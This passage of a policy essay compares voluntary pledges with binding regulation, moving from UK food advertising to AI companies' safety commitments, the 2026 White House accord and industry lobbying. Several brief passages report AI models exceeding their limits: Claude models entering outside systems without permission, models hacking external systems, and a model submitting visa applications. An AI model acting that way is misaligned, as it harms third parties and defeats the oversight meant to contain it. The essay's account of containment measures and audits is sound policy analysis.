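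The Responsibility Deal never produced a collective pledge on how companies promoted unhealthy food. Jebb called this "deeply disappointing" and said that, after such slow progress through voluntary action, the industry would find it hard to complain legitimately about regulation.

In 2022 Parliament passed a law banning advertisements for less healthy food and drink on television before 9 p.m. and in paid online advertising at any time. Food manufacturers, advertisers and broadcasters had opposed the restrictions, arguing that they would cost businesses a lot and do little for children's health. Kellogg's also sued the government unsuccessfully that year over related rules on where shops could display sugary cereals, arguing that officials should count the milk people add to cereal.

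Successive governments postponed the advertising law from January 2023 to January 2024, then to October 2025 and finally to 5 January 2026. The last delay followed a dispute over advertisements that promote a brand without showing a particular product. Companies feared that the law would cover these advertisements, and the government used the extra three months to write an exemption for brand advertising. In return, advertisers and broadcasters promised to follow the restrictions voluntarily from 1 October 2025.

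This pledge was easier to keep than most because it lasted only three months and a binding rule was due to replace it. It also did not cover the brand advertisements that companies most wanted to protect. Until January, the advertising regulator could not enforce the new restrictions against companies that broke the pledge.

The law came into force on schedule in January. Under a system of co-regulation, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which the advertising industry funds, handles complaints, and Ofcom has legal powers to act if companies do not comply. In July the ASA announced six rulings under the new law and banned advertisements by Mars and the fried-chicken chain Morley's (West, 2026, *ASA bans ads by Mars and Morley’s under new HFSS rules*). Two weeks later it banned advertisements by Domino's, which *Domino’s adverts banned under new HFSS advertising rules* (Restaurant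 Online, 2026) called the latest of several hospitality brands to break the rules. In November it banned advertisements by the chocolate makers Lindt and Tony's Chocolonely (Bhowmik, 2026, *Lindt, Tony’s Chocolonely fall foul of UK ad rules*).

*Mars rebuked again by UK watchdog over HFSS ad rules* (Bhowmik, 2026) reported in December that Mars had broken the rules again, by paying for an Instagram advertisement that offered cashback on its KIND snacks. The Obesity Health Alliance, a coalition of health groups, had complained about it. Business Quarter's *ASA ruling exposes interactive advertising risks* (2026) warns marketers that an advertisement that reveals a particular product only after someone interacts with it can break the rules. Without a count of all the food advertisements that companies ran, these rulings cannot show how common breaches are. But campaigners can now report a broken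 rule to a regulator that can ban the advertisement, which they could not do with a broken pledge under the Responsibility Deal.

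## AI companies' safety pledges and how far they have been kept

The US government assigned no one to check whether AI companies kept their first joint safety pledge, made at the White House in July 2023. British officials, by contrast, measured how much salt and sugar food companies took out of their products. AI companies have signed several more pledges since that first one, and most of the evidence about compliance comes from the companies' own documents.

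### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first commitments on 21 July 2023. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024, as Wang, Huang and colleagues recount in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). Each company promised to:

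1. test its models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, using both its own staff and outsiders
2. share information about risks with governments and other companies
3. protect the weights of its unreleased models (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy)
4. encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, for example by paying them
5. develop ways to identify AI-generated images and sound
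6. publish reports on its models' abilities, limits and safety tests
7. research harms to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
8. support the use of AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

The companies said they intended to follow these commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. Ee and O'Brien wrote in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that it was too early to tell whether the commitments would help bring about regulation or block it.

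The companies promised to test their models but did not explain how the results would affect a decision to release one. A company could discover that its model was good at planning cyberattacks, release it anyway, and still have kept its promise to test.

The scope was also narrow. The July text covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so a company that was always a year behind its rivals might never have had a model the pledge covered. In September, the White House changed the threshold for new signers, so that their pledges covered models more powerful than the company's own best model.

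### What the 2025 scores measure

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the text. The commitment on model weights, for instance, became three indicators: whether the company had cybersecurity practices for its weights, had a programme to detect insider threats, and limited access to the staff who needed it. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise. Scoring 16 companies took 480 judgements.

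The researchers used information available by the end of 2024. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so that each company controlled its own score by deciding what to publish.

| Result | Score |
|---|---|
| Highest company (OpenAI) | 83.3% |
| Average of all 16 companies | 53% |
| Lowest company (Apple) | 13% |
| Average on protecting model weights | 17% |

OpenAI's score is equivalent to meeting 25 of the 30 indicators. Apple's is equivalent to meeting four, but Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that four of the companies founded five days after the first commitments. Membership may have encouraged them to do more, but companies with large safety teams were probably more likely both to join the forum and to publish.

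The 17 per cent average measures how much companies disclose about guarding their models, not how well they guard them, so a practice that a company keeps to itself scores zero. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to tell potential thieves how it would catch them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that most companies could reveal more without harming their security or their business.

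Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights, while the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) averaged a little over half the available points. Some of the companies that scored zero largely do not develop models and had few weights to protect. Wang and colleagues criticise the White House for asking companies with very different businesses to make the same promises.

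The method can also overrate a company. A company that says on its website that it lets only a dozen engineers access its model weights and monitors all of them would score three out of three, even if it has since dropped these precautions. A competitor that takes the same precautions but publishes nothing about them would score zero.

The scores also don't show what the companies would have done without the pledge, a problem that arose with the 33/50 programme on toxic chemicals too. OpenAI, for example, had published a long safety report on GPT-4 four months before it signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they have done to meet each commitment, perhaps six months after making it, and say what they changed as a result. Until companies do this, the study is useful evidence of how open they are, but only weak evidence that they behave more or less safely.

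### Seoul, and promises to stop

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 addressed the gap that Ee and O'Brien had noticed. At a summit hosted by South Korea and Britain, 16 companies, including Chinese, Korean and Emirati ones, signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, and four more signed later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds beyond which a severe risk was intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

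This was a conditional pledge, like DuPont's promise to stop making CFCs. It improved on DuPont's by requiring companies to write down in advance what would make them stop. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in late 2025, well after the deadline. All twelve had signed the Seoul commitments, so about three-fifths of the signers had published a framework, which was the easiest commitment to check. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months, but took about six.

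Some frameworks changed how companies released their products. In May 2025 Anthropic added stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution over biological weapons that July, when it released an agent for ChatGPT. Both companies still released their products, so these cases show that the frameworks could make companies do extra work, but not whether they could make a company give up a model. About a week before the Opus release, Anthropic had also narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered some insiders with access to the systems that handle model weights.

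### How the conditions changed

Anthropic wrote its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. In it, the company promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind the models' abilities, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic removed that unilateral commitment in February 2026.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* magazine that it would not help anyone for the company to stop training while its competitors continued. Anthropic made the same argument in the new policy, saying that if careful developers paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development. It also gave more practical reasons, saying that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, that some of the security the most powerful models would need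 was very hard for one company to achieve alone, and that the political climate had turned against regulation.

Anthropic replaced its old promise with a commitment to publish a list of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside review of some reports. According to *TIME*, the company would still delay development if it believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

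The first of those conditions makes the promise much weaker. If five companies all made this promise, only one could be in the lead, so the other four would be free to continue. If the leader paused, a competitor would eventually overtake it, and the former leader could then resume. Such a pledge can delay development for about as long as the company's lead lasts.

Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, worried that without firm thresholds the danger could rise gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and had more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build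 it first, and that the organisers cited the February decision as part of their case.

The free-riding problem Anthropic describes is real, and a pause by one company might well achieve little. But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, when it made the promise. A promise to stop is easy to make while the dangerous models are years away. Anthropic changed its pledge openly rather than breaking it, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether the old version would have forced a pause in 2026. The pledge still failed the test of durability, because the company withdrew it as keeping it became more likely to be expensive.

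Other developers had already said that their safeguards could depend on what competitors did. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework so that it could relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its decision to adopt some protections might depend on whether other companies did the same. In September 2025 it added a category to the framework for models that could manipulate people on a large scale.

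A clause of this kind is reasonable for a single company, but when most of the leading companies have one, the least careful developer can loosen the promises of all the others. OpenAI's requirement to announce any adjustment is a useful safeguard because it would at least let the public see this happening.

### Late and missing safety reports

Anyone can check whether a company publishes a safety report when it releases a model. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published its first report on the model about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its report in August.

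OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a separate safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. This may have complied with the wording of the 2023 commitments, which covered only models more powerful than the existing frontier. It also shows that a company can limit what it reports by deciding which of its models the commitments cover.

The delays were short, but they matter because a report published before release gives outsiders a chance to object while the company can still hold the model back. When the report comes out three weeks after release, people are already using the model.

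### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI has also paused some of its work without waiting for its competitors. According to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026), the company announced on 18 August 2026 a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by being rewarded for success. From 20 September to 1 October it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

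In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes what it changed before resuming. Its frontier models now train without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the barriers meant to contain them. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before public release.

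These pauses are good evidence that a leading company can tolerate stopping for a week or two, but much weaker evidence that one would stop for a year. OpenAI paused to deal with particular faults and could expect to restart soon, whereas a company that had crossed a threshold in its framework might have no idea when adequate safeguards would exist.

During the second pause, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu recounts. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the newspaper had seen company emails in which executives called for faster testing. The pauses were a firm response after things went wrong, but the company had apparently been less willing to slow down beforehand.

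### The White House accord of 29 September 2026

OpenAI was still in its second pause when its president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The other signers were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which had both made the 2023 commitments, did not sign, although Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch that day.

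The accord followed a series of incidents in which AI models broke out of their tests. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The signers agreed that a company training and releasing frontier models should have four layers of control:

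1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
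4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

This is more specific about who inside a company is responsible than the 2023 commitments were. The third layer would also add outside verification, which the 2023 commitments included only in testing. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

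A company that ignores the accord faces no penalty under it, and Duball reports that nobody announced a mechanism for enforcing it. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out that the accord names no auditors, which left the companies to find their own. The auditor reports to the company's board, and none of the four layers requires anyone to tell the public or the government what the auditor found. If an auditor concluded that a company's controls had failed and the board did nothing, outsiders might never learn of it.

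President Trump defended leaving the companies to police themselves by saying it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". That argument is odd because the accord's third layer depends on an outsider doing so. Zuckerberg and Amodei both told reporters that the accord was "a start". Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) quotes the accord's suggestion that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

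### Senator Warner's bill, blocked the same day

Earlier that day, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had asked the Senate to pass a bill with binding rules on some of the same subjects. He sought unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) gives the bill's name as the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026.

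| | The accord | Warner's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standards | The companies, meeting regularly | An AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department |
| Who examines a model | An auditor the company hires | The board, with access at least 45 days before release |
| Reporting of incidents | Not among the four layers | Within 30 days, or 72 hours if there is an imminent threat to national security |
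| Legal force | None | Enforceable standards |

Companies could already offer the government early access to some models under an executive order issued in June. The order created a voluntary 30-day review window but gave officials no power to block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

Cruz said the bill would give too much authority to the new board and the Commerce Department, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted a federal law to deal with the growing number of state AI laws, and warned against legislating hastily. He was working on a separate bill about catastrophic risks with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat.

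There is no evidence that the companies caused Cruz's objection. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes technology executives publicly asking for regulation two weeks earlier, while Trump and Congress showed little urgency. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that talks between the parties had already stalled by the morning of the objection. The White House released the text of the accord later that day, after Cruz had objected, so the text cannot have persuaded him, although the meeting was not secret.

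House Speaker Mike Johnson gave better evidence that the accord might forestall a law. Asked about legislation after the White House meeting, he talked about the industry's "statement of principles" and its layers of internal and external review rather than what he wanted in a bill. But Johnson may have opposed a law anyway. He also said that technological change had made an earlier House report on AI legislation obsolete and that consensus was "elusive".

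Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator who sponsored the bill with Warner, doubted that companies preparing for some of the largest stock market listings in history would put restraint ahead of their share price. Anthropic and OpenAI had both been preparing to list. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that week that his company would delay its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". If he keeps to it, the delay is an example of the restraint that Schatz thought unlikely. Basu notes that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

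### What the signers have done since

On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Its first action came after a model Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026). The task force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action".

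They did not explain what refusing to tolerate it would involve. On 15 October the task force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. One of its leaders is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches and other problems, and Clayton is to help run a working group on the accord. The members discussed no new laws or rules at that meeting, as Stan reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

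The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force and the six companies agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them from a White House statement:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
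| End of December 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls into effect |
| End of January 2027 | Aim to convene a committee of independent directors to check compliance |

Unlike the 2023 commitments, the accord sets deadlines, though they are modest. A company has to hire an auditor by the end of December, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing any work. The companies promised only to "aim" to meet the deadline for the board committee. None of the deadlines had arrived by early December, so it was too soon to judge whether the signers were complying.

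News reports also differ on whether the pledges are binding. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Stan says the pledges are still voluntary, which is more accurate because the accord has no legal force.

In the same week, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft signed another pledge, the Dumfries House Principles. It grew out of a meeting that King Charles III held in Scotland two months earlier. The text was drafted by the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that works on relations between Britain and the United States. Its ten principles commit developers to building models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keeping humans in control of them. LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles are binding.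 An auditor could check whether a company had met the December deadlines, but to check whether a model was "honest by design", the auditor would first have to decide what that requires.

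## What AI companies have lobbied for and against

In Seoul in May 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI promised to publish safety frameworks. Three months later, California's legislature was about to vote on SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most powerful models to write such a framework, tell the truth about it and submit to audits. The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, said it asked large AI labs "to do what they've already committed to doing", according to *OpenAI exec says California’s AI safety bill might slow progress*.

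SB 1047 also went beyond the pledges by tying a developer's liability for a catastrophe to the quality of its safety policy and letting the state's attorney general ask a court to stop a company before anyone was hurt. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. California passed a narrower law, SB 53, in 2025. New York followed with the RAISE Act, and Illinois with SB 315.

### Anthropic

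Anthropic first asked for changes to SB 1047 and then gave it cautious support. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August 2024, it called the amended bill "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and said the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, though it was not certain (Anthropic, 2024). Legislators had dropped a planned new regulator and narrowed the state's power to act before any harm occurred. Anthropic still disliked what remained of that power, the short deadlines for reporting incidents, and whistleblower protections that it thought people could abuse.

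The letter also explained that pledges were not enough because some companies had no safety policy or only a vague one, and because nothing prevented a company from misleading the public about its policy or test results.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave his own account in a post on X on 7 December 2026, translated in full into Chinese in 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车* (2026). He wrote that SB 1047 had almost no chance unless at least one large AI company became neutral. He also wrote that he had drafted alternative versions, tried to soften the other companies' opposition and telephoned the governor. He felt that safety campaigners had mistaken an attempt to rescue the bill for an attempt to weaken it. It was probably both, because the changes that might have made the industry accept the bill also made it less strict.

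In September 2025 Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse SB 53 (KQED, 2025). Explaining how it would comply, Anthropic said the law would keep companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition grew. But it put its compliance plan in a new document and left its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, so the law did not stop it from dropping that policy's promise to pause in February 2026, the month after the law took effect.

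Amodei wrote that Anthropic had drafted a stronger version of SB 53, and that the bill's author had to compromise so that another large company would at least stay neutral. He also said that Anthropic later promoted stronger bills in five other states and played a key part in passing the Illinois law. Amodei is the only source for most of this, but PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* separately reports that Anthropic backed a bill in one of the five states, Massachusetts, that OpenAI objected to.

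### OpenAI

OpenAI opposed SB 1047. In a letter, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, supported the intent behind some provisions but argued that rules for frontier models should be "shaped and implemented at the federal level" rather than by "a patchwork of state laws". He also warned that the bill could drive companies out of California.

A company risks little by asking for a federal law instead of a state one when Congress is unlikely to act. In its letter, Anthropic agreed that the federal government might, in theory, handle national security risks best, but worried that Congress would not act in time. More than two years later, Congress still had not passed a law on frontier AI.

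In 2024 OpenAI argued that states should not regulate frontier models at all. It has since become more willing to accept state laws, provided it can shape them. In August 2025, while California's legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI asked Governor Gavin Newsom to treat companies as complying with the state's rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or a testing agreement with a federal agency. That would have let a voluntary agreement replace a state requirement. OpenAI and Anthropic both spoke in favour of the RAISE Act when New York's governor signed it that December, and repeated their calls for a federal law. In Massachusetts, OpenAI told legislators to consider a requirement similar to the one in an Illinois bill.

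### Google and Meta

Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, California's AI safety bill. Google said it would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", and Meta said it would "deter AI innovation", according to Local News Matters. Trade associations also lobbied against it. R Street Institute's *Elon Musk, OpenAI, Anthropic differ on California’s AI safety bill* describes a letter urging Newsom to veto the bill even after it was amended. NetChoice, whose members include Google and Meta, was one of the groups behind the letter.

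The Markup (2024) found that Google, Meta and Microsoft said little about the bill's whistleblower protections in their long letters to legislators, and Google declined to discuss them. These protections would have cost the companies little compared with liability or audits, and would have helped outsiders learn whether a company was keeping its pledges. The companies could have endorsed them while opposing the rest of the bill, though saying little about them doesn't show that the companies opposed them.

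### xAI and Elon Musk

Elon Musk said in August 2024 that California should probably pass SB 1047. His support was somewhat credible because the bill would probably have covered the models of his own company, xAI, although it would also have bound OpenAI, a rival he was suing.

Rob Keele, xAI's head of legal, and employees of other leading AI companies signed a statement supporting the bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm. The statement shows that some employees disagreed with their companies' lobbyists, but it did not commit any company.

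### Europe's AI Act

The companies' positions on the EU's AI Act have also varied. In 2022, while legislators were drafting it, OpenAI told EU officials that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system. A high-risk classification would have subjected the model to the strictest requirements. The final law has separate rules for general-purpose models, and in July 2025 the EU published a code that companies can sign to show that they comply.

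Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, although Google warned that the Act and the code could slow the development of AI in Europe. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta still had to comply with the Act and demonstrate its compliance in some other way.

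### Andreessen Horowitz and the campaign for federal override

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies but does not develop frontier models, so it had no safety pledge of its own. In a letter to Wiener on 2 August 2024, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) called his intentions laudable but said SB 1047 would hinder investment and create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles". Its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, have since helped fund a campaign for Congress to override state AI laws.

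According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), supporters of a federal override of state laws argue that 50 different sets of rules would slow American companies down and help China. Complying with conflicting laws can burden even a company that wants regulation. But an override also saves an industry from having to defeat bills one at a time. If five states each have an independent 30 per cent chance of passing a strict law, there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one will. A single act of Congress could block all five, and if it put nothing in their place, companies would face no binding rule.

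Supporters of a broad override of state AI laws first sought one in 2025, when a bill backed by President Trump included a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei opposed the freeze in the *New York Times* and asked Congress to instead require companies to be open about their safety work, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. The Senate removed the freeze from the bill. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order meant to limit states' ability to regulate AI.

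In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a federal law that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A week later, Anthropic urged Congress not to block state AI laws without first passing a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*, 2026).

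Many investors would prefer no new rules at all. The Associated Press reports in KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) that venture capitalists and company founders at a San Francisco technology festival, held less than two weeks after the White House accord, were delighted that the president wanted AI companies to regulate themselves.

### What lobbying totals leave out

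POGO found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 22 per cent more than in the previous quarter and nearly 60 per cent more than a year earlier. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

Federal disclosure forms name the subjects and bills that lobbyists worked on but not which side they took. If Anthropic spent a million dollars asking for mandatory testing and OpenAI spent a million asking for an override of state laws, the total would be the same as if both had fought regulation. POGO acknowledges that some companies favour more oversight. The money may have nothing to do with safety rules, since Nvidia, for example, cares a great deal about where it may sell its chips. The total also leaves out Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and the trade associations.

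Some election spending has supported regulation, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI Action, exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

### Money in the 2026 midterms

AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the November 2026 elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Some of the money went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, and some went to groups that do not have to name their donors. After the vote, Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, put AI super PACs' spending at $79 million across races for 68 House and Senate seats. That total measures spending rather than donations, so it can't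 be added to the $180 million.

Most of the spending came from two networks with opposing aims:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Major donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Anthropic |
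| Spending in New York's 12th District | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores |

In July, Stan reported that Anthropic's contribution could pay only for policy education. That restricted the company's own money but may have freed other donors' money for campaigning. Brockman gave as an individual, so his donations do not represent OpenAI's policy. Still, he is the company's president, and Leading the Future campaigned against a co-author of the RAISE Act, which OpenAI had publicly supported.

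Bores was that co-author, and he was running for a Democratic nomination in June. The two networks spent about $23 million on the contest, almost 30 per cent of the $79 million total. Leading the Future opposed Bores, who came second to Micah Lasher, another candidate who had campaigned on AI safety and wanted AI rules. Its campaign against him may still deter legislators elsewhere, since few could expect $15 million in support.

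Leading the Future spent about $10 million more in the general election, mostly on safe seats. The industry's largest spending in a competitive race was in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the super PACs had been changing their tactics in response to a backlash from both parties.

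*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that candidates backed by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided. This looks even worse for the industry, but the count combines two industries, and cryptocurrency groups spent about $170 million of the $250 million total, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026).

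The results are also poor evidence of what voters think about AI laws. Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes their win partly to anger about data centres. Most Republicans lost regardless of which AI network had backed them, so the national swing probably mattered more than the advertisements.

### The bill that Anthropic circulated

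On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. In June the company had called for mandatory testing and for government power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The draft included both ideas, but safety campaigners thought it would leave the public less protected.

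*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's main terms. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check AI companies' models. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the department.

The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. If tests showed that a model was about to help criminals disable hospital computers, likely causing 40 deaths and $600 million in damage, the government could not block it.

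Even above those thresholds, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the judge would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

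The draft would also have overridden state laws on safety disclosures, outside evaluation and incident reports, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. It would have left state laws on child safety and civil rights in place.

Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July. That bill would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI, but it set standards for evaluators and required them to be licensed. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, warned that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft also barred state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this could make it even harder to get a court order against a dangerous model.

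Hashim's other main objection was that the draft did not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counted as a safe model. Because the draft would have overridden state laws, only Congress could have made the rules stricter. In its 2024 letter on SB 1047, Anthropic had suggested that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years. Its own draft appeared just over two years later and gave no one the power to write such rules.

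Hashim did find some improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including better provisions on security and on AI systems that automate AI research. He saw the rest as the work of a company trying to protect itself from a hostile administration. Earlier in the year the government had sent Anthropic an export control directive, and the company had taken two of its models offline for everyone. That experience gave Anthropic an understandable reason to want a judge involved. But a bill designed to restrain one administration would also restrain later ones that had good grounds to act.

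An Anthropic spokesperson at first defended the draft bill as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Within days, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

In his December post, Amodei went further and accepted responsibility for two mistakes. He wrote that the override was too broad and that the company should not have made the text look like a complete bill. Some congressional offices had asked for the company's framework in legislative language, and he had not read the result. He said it was never meant to be a full proposal or even the starting point for negotiations. That is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's October statement, which called it a bill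 and urged Congress to act on its policies.

He still defended the requirement to go to court. He argued that agencies tend to be more rigorous when they have to justify their decisions to a judge, and often become lax when their discretion is unlimited. This is plausible, but he gave no examples. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the Peach Bottom plant in 1987 without needing a judge's permission first. A law could give an AI regulator similar power and let the company challenge the order in court afterwards. The regulator would still have to justify its order, but the model would be offline in the meantime.

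Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would support mandatory testing and audits, access for evaluators similar to employees', and waiting periods to slow down AI systems that help build their successors. He said federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed, which would reverse the draft's approach to state laws. People outside the company had responded coldly to his proposals, according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

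### Pledges compared with positions on laws

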